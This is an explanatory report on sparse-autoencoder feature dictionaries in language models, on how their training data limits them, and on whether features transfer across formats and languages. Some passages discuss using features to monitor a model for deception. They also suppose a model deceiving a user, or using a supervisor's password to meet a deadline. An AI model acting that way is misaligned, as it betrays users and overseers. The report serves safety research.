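# Abstract features in language models and inputs outside the dictionary's training data

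## What is a feature dictionary, and how does its training data limit it?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its behavior comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, rather than from rules written by developers, so people have to find out afterwards what it will do. They mostly use behavioral tests, in which they run the model on chosen inputs and judge only the outputs. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies the computations inside the network. One of its main tools is the feature dictionary, a large set of directions in the model's internal activity, each meant to stand for one concept.

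A behavioral test covers only the inputs somebody tried. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 prompts at random and the model fails on none of them. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{3000}$, which drops to 5 percent when $p$ is about 0.001. So the tester can say with 95 percent confidence that the model fails on fewer than about 1 prompt in 1,000. A model with millions of users could still fail thousands of times a day within that limit. The limit also applies only to prompts from the source the tester sampled, and not to out-of-distribution prompts, meaning prompts from a different kind of data. A model could handle every ordinary customer question and fail on every prompt in some format the tester never thought of, and testing another million customer questions would not reveal it.

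Knowing a network's mechanisms might help researchers predict its behavior on inputs they haven't tested. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network partly as being able to predict its behavior from its mechanisms, even on arbitrary inputs. But researchers learn a feature dictionary from a sample of text, so it may not accurately describe the network's mechanisms on inputs outside that sample.

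### Activations and superposition

For each token, each layer of a model computes a list of numbers, often thousands of them, called the activation. Many neurons, the single units in a network, seem to respond to several unrelated things rather than to one concept. For example, a famous neuron in an image model responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in the space of activations, and each number in the list of activations is one dimension. A list of $m$ numbers has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another. Any further direction must overlap with some of the others, so a measurement along one direction also picks up some of the features that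 overlap with it.

Shi and colleagues consider three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, each representing one concept. If only one concept is present, with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. Setting the negative readings to zero recovers the concept's strength exactly, so two numbers can represent three concepts. But if all three concepts are present with equal strength, the directions cancel, and the activation is the same as when no concept is present. The arrangement works only if the concepts rarely occur together, and how often they do depends on the text.

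Cammarata disputes this picture in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), arguing that researchers misread the classic evidence. Much of that evidence came from one image model, and Cammarata blames its apparent tangle on architectural problems and weak tools. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons in language models add to the output. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. If Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap are right, analysts may need dictionaries less than the field assumed, but they would still have to choose the texts on which to observe neurons. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) raises this point against the recent work on neurons and asks for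 tests on gibberish, malicious prompts and patterns that a model must pick up within a single prompt.

### How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary

Most dictionaries come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rebuilds each activation from a few features. The SAE is trained on activations saved while a language model processes text, and that text is the dictionary's training data. For *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), researchers ran a model over the Pile, a large public collection of web text, saved the activations at one layer, and trained their autoencoders on 5 to 50 million of them.

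Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's production models. Write $a$ for an activation, a list of $D$ numbers, and $F$ for the number of features in the dictionary. The autoencoder's reconstruction of the activation is

$$\hat{a} = c + s_1(a)\,d_1 + s_2(a)\,d_2 + \dots + s_F(a)\,d_F$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, itself a list of $D$ numbers. The number $s_i(a)$ is how strongly that feature is active, and $c$ is a fixed offset. The strengths come from the encoder, the part of the autoencoder that decides which features are active:

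$$s_i(a) = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot a + t_i)$$

The encoder holds a second list of $D$ numbers for each feature, $e_i$. It multiplies this list with the activation entry by entry, sums the results and adds the number $t_i$, which works as a threshold. ReLU turns anything negative into zero. Training adjusts all these weights and offsets to make the following loss small:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\|a_n-\hat{a}_n\|^2 + \lambda\,\big(s_1(a_n)\,\|d_1\| + \dots + s_F(a_n)\,\|d_F\|\big)\Big)$$

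The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalizes each active feature in proportion to its strength and the length of its direction, which keeps the number of active features low. The constant $\lambda$ scales this penalty. The sum over $n$, divided by $N$, averages over only the $N$ sampled activations $a_1, \dots, a_N$.

A toy dictionary shows the arithmetic. Take activations of three numbers and four features, with the directions $(1, 0, 0)$ for earthquakes, $(0, 0.6, 0.8)$ for bridges, $(0, 0.8, -0.6)$ for cooking and $(-1, 0, 0)$ for contract law. Each direction has length 1. Let the encoder use the same four lists, with a threshold of $-0.1$ for every feature, and set the offset $c$ to zero. Now suppose the word "bridge" in a news report about an earthquake produces the activation $(2.1, 1.8, 2.4)$. The encoder computes $2.1 -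 0.1 = 2.0$ for earthquakes and $3.0 - 0.1 = 2.9$ for bridges. Cooking comes out at $-0.1$ and contract law at $-2.2$, which ReLU turns into zeros. The reconstruction is then

$$2.0 \times (1, 0, 0) + 2.9 \times (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0,\ 1.74,\ 2.32)$$

The reconstruction differs from the true activation by $(0.1, 0.06, 0.08)$, a squared error of 0.02. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the two active features add a penalty of 0.49, so the loss on this token is 0.51.

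Real dictionaries are far bigger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On an average token, fewer than 300 features were active, and together they explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Up to about a third of the variance was left unexplained. Shi and colleagues point out that a dictionary's size doesn't show how many concepts the model has, because the researcher picks that size, $F$, before training. In the 34-million dictionary, about 65 percent of the features never activated in a check of 10 million tokens.

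### Probes, steering, and base and chat models

A linear probe tests for a concept chosen in advance. A researcher labels texts as having the concept or not, then fits a simple classifier to the model's activations on them. Sharkey and colleagues warn that a probe picks up correlations, so it can succeed on a property that the model never uses. A poor score is also hard to interpret. Shi and colleagues describe two independent, equally frequent concepts stored in opposite directions on a single number. No linear readout explains more than half the variance of either concept, however rare they are, but a readout with a ReLU becomes nearly perfect as they become rare.

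Steering tests whether a model uses a feature. The experimenter raises or lowers the feature while the model runs and checks whether the output changes as the feature's supposed meaning would suggest. Shone and Dunlap (2026) observe in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors all need a trained dictionary or labeled data, so each depends on somebody's choice of examples.

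A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. A chat model is a base model trained further as an assistant, which includes learning to follow instructions and to refuse some of them.

### What the sample does to the dictionary

Training keeps a feature only if it helps to rebuild activations in the sample. In the toy example, removing the earthquake direction raises the loss on that one token by 4.2, from 0.51 to 4.71. But training uses the average loss over the sample, so if such tokens make up one in a thousand, the feature lowers the average loss by 0.0042. At one in ten million the reduction is 0.00000042, and if the sample contains no earthquakes it is zero. Since the dictionary has a fixed number of features, a direction that helps slightly on common text can take the place of one that would help much more on rare text.

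*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows this in a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. The researchers trained two dictionaries on the same layer, one with web text from the Pile and the other with chatbot conversations from LmSys-Chat-1M. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers also put the web text in the model's chat format, so formatting alone cannot explain the differences. Each dictionary did better on its own kind of data. On conversations, the chat dictionary explained 81 percent of the variance and the web dictionary explained 75 percent. On web text, the chat dictionary explained 74 percent and the web dictionary explained 81 percent.

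The gap was much larger for refusal, a concept that safety researchers care about. Earlier work had found a "refusal direction", the average difference between the model's activations at the end of harmful requests and at the end of harmless ones. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to approximate this direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary did. The closest web feature seemed to respond to talk of harm in general, often on words like "bomb", whereas the chat feature responded at the end of a harmful request, just before a refusal. The researchers' explanation matches the arithmetic above: harmful instructions are too scarce in web text to justify using one of the dictionary's roughly 32,000 places.

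Some of this difference may be due to chance, because the Qwen researchers trained only one dictionary on each collection, and dictionaries vary even when the data do not. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports that dictionaries of 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent of their features, though they differed only in their random starting weights. A single missing feature is therefore weak evidence about the training text. But chance is unlikely to explain the overall Qwen result, because the dictionary trained on each collection performed best on that collection. The Qwen dictionaries were also of the ReLU type, which was more stable in the experiments with random starting weights.

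Sharkey and colleagues cite similar evidence from Makelov and colleagues, who replaced the activations of GPT-2 small, an older model, with a dictionary's reconstructions. Performance fell by 10 percent when the dictionary was trained on text specific to the task, and by 40 percent when it was trained on the full range of text. Shi and colleagues note that the broader dictionaries were tuned less, which may account for part of the gap.

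A dictionary can also fail to separate features that always occur together in its training sample. If two features occur together in every sampled activation, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026). The loss may even favor merging them. Suppose that every earthquake in the toy sample damaged a bridge and produced the same activation as before. One merged direction along $(2.1, 1.8, 2.4)$ could reconstruct it exactly, with a strength of about 3.66 and a loss of 0.37, compared with 0.51 for two separate features. The analyst could not tell from that sample that the model represents earthquakes and bridges separately.

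In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should treat all such findings as statistical estimates, whose uncertainty comes partly from the finite sample of inputs. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They warn that sparse autoencoders can likewise yield plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

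### How features get their labels

The directions in a finished dictionary come without labels. To find out what a feature stands for, an analyst searches a body of text for the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they share, so the feature's label also depends on a sample of text. With millions of features, another language model usually reads the passages and writes a short label. Templeton and colleagues illustrated their features with passages from the 20 text inputs that activated each one most, all from the dictionary's own training data.

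*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the text used to study it. The researchers searched four collections of sentences for those that most activated given neurons in BERT, an early language model. In questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of a song. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described characters pulling out documents and walkie-talkies. Anyone who had searched only one collection would have given the neuron a simple but wrong label. Across the four collections, the researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

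Bolukbasi and colleagues also ran the search on randomly chosen directions. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 82 percent of the resulting sets of ten sentences, about the same as for neurons (80 percent), compared with 14 percent for sentences drawn at random. A clear pattern among the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents anything in the model. The study tested neurons and random directions rather than features from a sparse autoencoder, so its figures do not carry over to dictionaries, but its advice to check an interpretation on several collections of text does.

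Besides reading the top passages, Templeton and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well the labels of four selected features fitted about 1,000 activating examples each. The strongest activations fitted well. This measures specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the feature is active. They had more difficulty measuring sensitivity, which is whether the feature is active whenever the concept is present. Low sensitivity is the more dangerous fault for an analyst who wants warning of something new, because an inactive feature could mean either that the concept is absent or that it is present but undetected.

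### Three sets of data

Any claim that a feature means X therefore depends on the data the model was trained on, the data the dictionary was trained on, and the data the labeler saw. These three datasets can differ a good deal, as with the Claude and Qwen dictionaries.

| Dictionary | The model learned from | The dictionary learned from | The labeler saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Pretraining data, then chat-formatted data | Text similar to part of the pretraining data, with no images and no chat-formatted conversations | The strongest examples in the dictionary's own text |
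| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, web version | General text, then training as an assistant | 400 million tokens of web text | About 4 million tokens of chatbot conversations |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, chat version | General text, then training as an assistant | 400 million tokens of chatbot conversations | About 4 million tokens of chatbot conversations |

An input can be new to one of these collections and familiar to another. For example, a harmful chat request is familiar to the Qwen model and to the people who labeled its features, but such requests are almost absent from the web dictionary's training data. A feature transfers if it keeps its meaning on kinds of input that were missing from its dictionary's training data. When the model itself was trained on plenty of similar text, transfer requires only that the model use the same direction there and that the encoder detect it. When an input is unlike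 anything in the model's own training data, the model may not use its concepts in the usual way at all, and a larger sample of familiar text would not reveal that. Even if a feature responds correctly to an unfamiliar input, the analyst may misread it because its label was written from a narrower set of examples.

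## Why might abstract features reach beyond that data?

A dictionary could be useful outside its training data if its features stand for general concepts. Suppose a dictionary learns a feature for deception from novels and news stories. If the model uses the same internal direction when it deceives a user in a chat, the feature should respond there too, even though the dictionary's training data contained no chats. An analyst could then recognize deception in a situation that nobody had thought to test.

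Templeton and colleagues gave the main early statement of this argument. They wrote that one hope for interpretability is that it can be a "test set for safety". A test set is data that developers keep out of training to check whether a model has learned something general. Interpretability would similarly show whether a model that seems safe during training will also be safe in use. This only works if what analysts learn about the model also holds out-of-distribution.

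Templeton and colleagues saw two reasons for optimism. Features learned only from text responded to images, and many features responded both to abstract discussion of a concept and to concrete examples of it. The second observation matters because people write a lot about deceptive machines, but a text sample may contain no example of a real machine deceiving someone. A dictionary trained on the discussion might still detect real deception when it occurs. The researchers called both observations very preliminary and warned against inferring too much from them.

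Even when a topic is discussed in the training data, though, the dictionary may lack the feature an analyst needs. The Qwen web dictionary had a feature for talk of harm but no good one for refusal.

### Abstract features in Claude 3 Sonnet

One feature in the smallest Claude dictionary was active on a short Python function that misspelled "right" as "rihgt". The feature could have represented typos, Python or something broader, so Templeton and colleagues varied the example. It responded to the same typo in C and Scheme, but not in an English request for directions. It also responded to a division by zero and to a function call with invalid input, neither of which involved a typo. The label "errors in code" fits all these results, while each narrower label conflicts with at least one.

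The "code error" label is still inexact. The forum post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the feature also fires on many things that are not code errors. An analyst could ignore weak activations, but would then miss some real errors. The code tests show that the feature is broad, but not that it works on unfamiliar material, because its strongest examples in the dictionary's training data already included faulty programs in several languages.

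Another feature was active on the names of functions that add numbers. It responded to the function name "bar" when a program defined "bar" as addition, but not when the program defined it as multiplication. The researchers then wrote two programs that each contained one function for adding and another for multiplying, and that differed only in which of the two "bar" called. The feature responded to "bar" only when "bar" called the adding function. The word "bar" doesn't suggest addition, and both programs contained a plus sign, so the feature can't depend on wording alone. It tracks something the model computes from the definitions, which is why it could respond correctly to a program that nobody has written before.

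A third feature responded both to code with security flaws and to abstract discussion of such flaws. The argument depends on this kind of breadth, but it makes monitoring harder, because an analyst can't tell from the feature alone whether the model is writing a vulnerable program or explaining one. Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying. Sharkey and colleagues accept that it may be hard to separate features that merely recognize deception from mechanisms that cause it, but argue that a warning covering both could still help people catch real deception.

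Among these text examples, the chat format provides the best evidence of transfer. The dictionary's training data included other kinds of written dialogue but no chat-formatted conversations. Even so, a feature for dialogue and assistants, learned from ordinary text, was active on a wide variety of chat prompts. When the researchers set this feature to minus two times its highest observed value, Claude answered "Who are you?" by calling itself a person.

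### Steering a feature where it was inactive

Templeton and colleagues labeled features from the contexts where they were active, then raised some of them in contexts where they had been inactive. Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge when the researchers set the bridge's feature to ten times its highest observed value. Raising the code-error feature on a correct program made the model produce an error message. Raising the addition feature made it report that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3 and explain that the function computes a sum. Raising the security-flaw feature made it write a program that copied text into too little memory, a classic vulnerability.

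Without these results, a label could be just a summary of the passages somebody happened to read. Steering tests the label against effects that were not used to choose it. It also shows that later layers respond to the direction as expected in places where it does not normally occur, which an analyst needs to be true when a feature turns up somewhere new. Many of the steering prompts were in the chat format, so the effects carried over to that format too.

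Templeton and colleagues also built directions from the same few examples they had used to find certain features, by subtracting activations on the examples without the concept from activations on those with it. Steering along these directions usually did not change the output as expected, even where steering with the dictionary's feature did. This suggests that the dictionary had found directions the model uses. The comparison covered only a few cases, and they say it doesn't show that such methods are worse in general.

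All this steering used values several times higher than any the researchers had observed. It shows what effects a direction can have at those values, which may differ from its effects at ordinary strength.

### The steps in the argument

For knowledge of a dictionary to predict behavior on unfamiliar inputs, six things have to be true:

1. The model uses the same direction for a concept in familiar and unfamiliar contexts.
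2. The dictionary learns this direction from familiar examples.
3. The encoder detects the direction in unfamiliar contexts.
4. The label names the right concept.
5. The feature has the same effect on behavior in the unfamiliar context.
6. The effects of several active features combine in a predictable way.

Monitoring requires only the first four. An analyst who just wants a warning when the model represents deception needs only the right feature to activate under the right label. Predicting what the model will do requires all six, and Sharkey and colleagues describe this as harder than monitoring but more desirable.

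Sharkey and colleagues trace much of mechanistic interpretability to the hypothesis that neural networks generalize because they share computation between cases. This hypothesis gives a general reason to expect a model to reuse directions. If a model had a separate direction for earthquakes in every kind of text, it would have to learn the consequences of earthquakes again for each one. With a shared direction, it can use what it learns from news reports when it reads a novel.

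Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), which describes a set of internal patterns called the J-space, offers recent support that does not depend on a feature dictionary. Once the pattern for "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent, according to a short summary of the work, *A global emergent workspace in language models (J-space)*. But the J-space plays no part in most of what a model does, including fluent speech and recall of simple facts, so this evidence covers only some of the model's processing. Reuse across tasks is also not quite the same as reuse across kinds of text. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) note that interpretability needs features that hold across domains, while the same feature can often appear differently in each.

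Whether the encoder detects a shared direction depends on what else the activation contains. Write an activation on unfamiliar text as $a = k\,d_i + r$, where $k$ is the strength of the concept and $r$ is everything else the model represents at that token. Before the ReLU, the encoder computes

$$e_i \cdot a + t_i = k\,(e_i \cdot d_i) + e_i \cdot r + t_i$$

The term $k\,(e_i \cdot d_i)$ depends only on the concept and is the same in every context. The term $e_i \cdot r$ is interference from the rest of the activation. Dictionary training discourages this interference on the sampled text, where it would cause reconstruction errors, but not on other text.

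In the toy dictionary, an earthquake of strength 2.1 gives a reading of 2.0. Suppose the same earthquake appears in a poem, but the dictionary was trained on data without poetry. If the verse adds $(0, -1.5, 0.5)$ to the activation, the reading is still 2.0. If the verse adds $(-2.2, 0, 1)$, the encoder computes $2.1 - 2.2 - 0.1 = -0.2$, which ReLU sets to zero. The feature is then inactive even though the earthquake contributes as much as before. Verse that adds $(1, 0, 0)$ would instead produce a reading of 0.9 in a poem with no earthquake.

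Real activations have far more than three dimensions, which helps the argument. Two random directions of length 1 in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically overlap by only about 1/64, so most unfamiliar material should interfere very little. But a model's directions are not random, and in the Claude dictionaries, features for related concepts tended to have similar directions. Interference is therefore most likely from material that resembles the concept without being an instance of it.

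A feature's label can be wrong even when the encoder works. If Templeton and colleagues had tested the code-error feature only on misspelled Python, they might have labeled it a typo detector and then misinterpreted its activation on a division by zero.

A correctly labeled feature may also matter less to the output than its activity suggests. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude a prompt about the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed features one at a time to see how much each contributed to the answer, Sacramento. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that contributed most. The feature for Bryant's team, the Los Angeles Lakers, was among the five that contributed most, but 69 other features were more active. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, but it shows that an analyst who reads only the most active features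 on a new input could miss those that contribute most to the answer.

The last step, predictable combination, depends on the linear representation hypothesis. In the version Sharkey and colleagues describe, a model represents several concepts together by adding their directions, and a concept's intensity is the length of its contribution. They report that the strongest form of the hypothesis, in which every concept works this way, is false for some models. Even when directions add, the combined effect of two features may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a later part of the model computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + y - 1.5)$ from the strengths $x$ and $y$ of two features. The result is 0 if one feature has strength 1 and the other is absent, but 0.5 if both have strength 1. An analyst who steered each feature separately to a strength of 1 would see no effect and wrongly conclude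 that the pair is harmless.

### Three kinds of novelty

How much of the argument is in doubt depends on what is new about an input. Some inputs express a known concept in a new form, such as another language or the chat format. Images are an extreme case for a dictionary trained on text. The dictionary already has a feature for the concept, but the model may not use the same direction in the new form, or the encoder may not detect that direction.

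In a **new combination**, known concepts occur together for the first time. The model may represent each concept as usual, but the concepts can interfere with one another in the encoder, and their joint effect may differ from their separate effects. In the toy dictionary, the directions for earthquakes and contract law are exact opposites, so a legal dispute over earthquake insurance could leave both features inactive. New combinations matter for safety because a dangerous situation may consist of ordinary parts. A model might be trained on millions of documents about passwords, deadlines and supervisors, then encounter for the first time a case in which using a supervisor's password would let it meet a deadline.

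A **new concept** is one that the dictionary lacks. The argument fails here because the dictionary never learned a direction for the concept, and a better encoder or better labels for the existing features can't fix that. If the model has the concept, a dictionary trained on other text might include it. Otherwise, there is no established direction to find, and the model has to handle the input with whatever related concepts it has.

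An input can be new in more than one way. For example, a request in an unfamiliar language may also contain a new combination of topics. An analyst could not tell from a failure on that request alone whether the language or the combination was responsible.

### The hope of ruling out harmful mechanisms

Besides finding features that work in unfamiliar contexts, some researchers hope to list all of a model's features and show that certain harmful mechanisms do not exist. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) presents such a list as a promising way to become confident that a model will never deliberately deceive people. Because a complete list would in a sense cover the network's behavior, it might also expose "unknown unknowns", safety problems that nobody had thought to look for.

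Olah (2023) explains in *Interpretability Dreams* why checking a model's features would differ from testing. A claim such as "a model will never lie" is about the worst case on any input, whereas machine learning normally measures averages over one distribution of inputs. Nobody can check every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{470}$ prompts of 100 tokens. A complete set of features would be a far shorter list to check. Olah calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and sees a significant chance that the research direction won't work. It would require both a solution to superposition and a way to analyze very large models.

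Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a strong version of this hope from weaker ones. In the strong version, researchers would show that no mechanism in the model could make it deliberately misbehave, which would take substantial progress in both finding and describing a model's parts. A weaker version concerns one kind of harm. If researchers identified all of a model's components and found none related to biological weapons, they could predict that the model probably can't explain how to make one. Even basic descriptions of the components might be enough for this prediction.

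A list of features helps only if their effects combine predictably, because there are too many combinations to check one by one. The largest Claude dictionary had about 12 million features that ever became active, which form about $3 \times 10^{20}$ different sets of three.

A dictionary must be much more complete to prove that a concept is absent from a model than to detect one that is present. A good feature for deception could give a useful warning in an unfamiliar context even if the rest of the dictionary is incomplete. But if an incomplete dictionary has no feature for biological weapons, that is very weak evidence that the model lacks the concept.

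### Concepts the model has and the dictionary lacks

This gap between model and dictionary is the first serious objection to the argument, and Templeton and colleagues documented it themselves. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London when asked, and it could name dozens of streets in many of them. But in the dictionary of 34 million features, the researchers found features for only about 60 percent of the boroughs. The model could likewise act on a dangerous concept that had no specific feature in the dictionary.

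The researchers then looked at chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each group. Whether a dictionary had a feature for a concept depended closely on how often the concept's name occurred in text similar to the training data. A dictionary had an even chance of including a concept whose frequency was slightly below one divided by the dictionary's number of active features. For the largest Claude dictionary, that is a little less than one mention in 12 million tokens. By the same rule, a dictionary would need about a billion active features to have an even chance of including a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

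Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether the deciding factor was a concept's frequency in the model's training data or in the dictionary's, because the two datasets were very similar. The Qwen experiment, which changed only the dictionary's data, suggests that this data matters. Researchers can choose the dictionary's data, so they can add text about dangers they already know of, but not about dangers nobody has imagined.

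Larger dictionaries would also recover more of the model's features. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. Finding every feature in every layer with their methods would have taken much more computing power than training the model.

A dictionary may still represent a concept that lacks its own feature through a combination of other features. Templeton and colleagues point out that a feature for large cities that are not capitals and a feature for places in New York State would together identify New York City. An unfamiliar danger might likewise be represented by several familiar features. The analyst would then have to recognize the danger from a combination of labels, none of which names it.

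## Do features respond to the same meaning in other languages and scripts?

A translation keeps the meaning of a text but changes nearly all of its words, so it is a good test of whether a feature represents a general concept. Templeton and colleagues tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Greek and Vietnamese, after removing any English in parentheses. In every example, the bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature in the dictionary. The feature can't depend on a single spelling, because the Greek sentence writes the sound of "Golden Gate" in Greek letters and the Russian one translates the name.

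The check covered one feature and a handful of sentences. It shows that the feature is abstract, but it is weak evidence that the feature transfers to languages outside the dictionary's training data, because that data presumably included the languages tested. The encoder could have learned to detect the bridge in Russian from Russian sentences. A real test of transfer would need a dictionary trained without the language being tested.

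### Grammar in 23 languages

Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, came closer to such a test. They trained dictionaries on 250 million tokens of the Pile, which is mostly English, and then looked for shared features in 23 languages. They studied Llama-3-8B, whose own training text was more than 90 percent English, and Aya-23-8B, which was designed for those 23 languages.

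The researchers studied grammatical concepts such as plural number, past tense and feminine gender. For each concept in each language, they trained a linear probe on sentences with grammatical annotations. They then estimated how much each dictionary feature contributed to the probe's output and listed the 32 most influential. To compare the lists for different languages, they divided the number of features on both lists by the number on either. This ratio is called the Jaccard overlap. For two sets of features $A$ and $B$, it is

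$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The overlap is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they share no features. For some concepts it reached 0.5, which means that two sets of 32 features had about 21 in common. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

The probes depended heavily on these shared features. When the researchers removed every feature that appeared on the lists of at least two languages, the probes' average performance on Llama-3-8B fell to 61 percent, close to chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 64 percent, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop.

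Steering gave more mixed results. Brinkmann and colleagues had Llama-3-8B translate between English, French, German and Turkish while they held one feature at an artificial value. This often changed a past-tense translation to the present tense, or a masculine one to the feminine, and rarely disturbed other grammatical properties. But for some concepts, changing one feature was often not enough, and some features that strongly influenced a probe had little effect on the text the model wrote. The researchers also had to adjust the steering strength for each concept and language. It was therefore easier to predict what kind of effect a feature would have in another language than how large the effect would be.

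Brinkmann and colleagues also tested the Llama dictionary on languages other than English. They replaced the model's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how well the model predicted text. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well as it does with its own activations, and 0 means it predicts as badly as it does with those activations set to zero. The dictionary scored 0.93 on English and French, 0.90 on German, 0.85 on Turkish and 0.81 on Chinese. The shortfall from 1 was therefore about two and a half times as large on Chinese as on English.

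This is fairly good evidence that a dictionary can work on languages that were scarce in its training data. It doesn't show that a dictionary can work on a language absent from that data, because the Pile includes some text in languages other than English. Grammar is also an easy case. Nearly every sentence marks tense or number, so even a small sample contains many examples, whereas a concept like deception is much rarer.

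### How much models share between languages

Larger models seem to share more features between languages. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. When researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active. These triggered a feature for largeness, which the model expressed in the language of the question. The dictionary also had features specific to French and to Chinese, so its training data almost certainly included text in those languages. The results are therefore evidence of abstraction, but not of transfer to languages outside that data.

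Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a follow-up in which the overlap between translations rose as the samples got longer. Longer texts might just collect more activations unrelated to meaning, so the researchers compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences. The last sentences overlapped more, although they were not longer on average. For unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first. Both results suggest that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more text. If so, a feature may be less reliable on a short message in another language than on a long one.

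Models might share features across languages only because they convert everything into English internally. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (Harrasse, Draye and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small models from scratch on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20 to 90 percent of the training text, depending on the model, and another model was trained without English. The researchers then learned features with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and use features in one layer to predict what parts of that layer and later layers compute.

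For each feature, they counted the text samples in each language that activated it. If $p_l$ is the share of those samples in language $l$, the feature's multilingual score is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 5}\sum_{l=1}^{5} p_l \log p_l$$

Scores range from 0 for a feature active in only one language to 1 for a feature active equally often in all five. A feature active equally often in two languages scores about 0.43. In the 12-layer models, average scores were low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again toward the output. The pattern was the same whether English dominated or was absent, so these models didn't need English to develop shared features. Models with only four layers did not show the rise.

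The model trained on 90 percent English text is the most relevant to unfamiliar inputs, because each of the other languages made up only 2.5 percent of its training text. It still developed shared features in its middle layers. But Harrasse and colleagues deliberately trained their dictionaries on equal amounts of all five languages. Their results therefore show that a model can reuse its features in a language that was rare in its training text, but they don't show that a dictionary's features would work in a language that was rare in the dictionary's training data. A high score also shows only that a feature is active in many languages, so a feature that responds to something like sentence position could still score 1.

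*Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) reports that similar models can differ widely in how many features they share between languages. The study had five models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters solve the same school mathematics problems in six languages, and compared the 128 features active at matching distances from the end of each solution. Gemma-3-4B shared 87 to 96 percent of its active features between languages, depending on the layer, but Llama-3.2-3B shared only 4 to 6 percent. In two Qwen models, the proportion rose with depth from 11–15 percent to 50–62 percent.

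The Llama figure is hard to reconcile with the shared grammar features that Brinkmann and colleagues found in a larger Llama model. Part of the difference may come from what each team counted. Brinkmann and colleagues selected features for their influence on a particular concept, whereas Bogdanov and Huang counted every feature active at one position in solutions that the model had written separately in each language. The positions they compared may fall at different steps of the argument. The Llama dictionaries also had very little training data, because Llama solved only 60 problems in all six languages. That left about 46,000 activations per layer to train a dictionary of 12,288 features. The low percentage may therefore reflect poor dictionaries as much as the model.

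In another experiment, which matters more for predicting behavior, Bogdanov and Huang took features that were active in two languages on the same problem, replaced their strengths in one language with those from the other, and measured how much the model's next-token predictions changed. They also trained a second set of dictionaries to produce similar features for the same problem in every language. This made the features more similar between languages at nearly every layer of every model. But in Gemma, each exchanged feature changed the predictions more than with the first set at all 16 layers tested. A feature can therefore be active in two languages without having the same effect in both.

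### One language in two scripts

A translation often changes the script as well as the language, so it is hard to tell which change affects a feature's response. Serbian allows a cleaner comparison because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert one into the other by fixed rules without losing information. Karne (2026) used this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* to separate the effects of script, language, wording and meaning.

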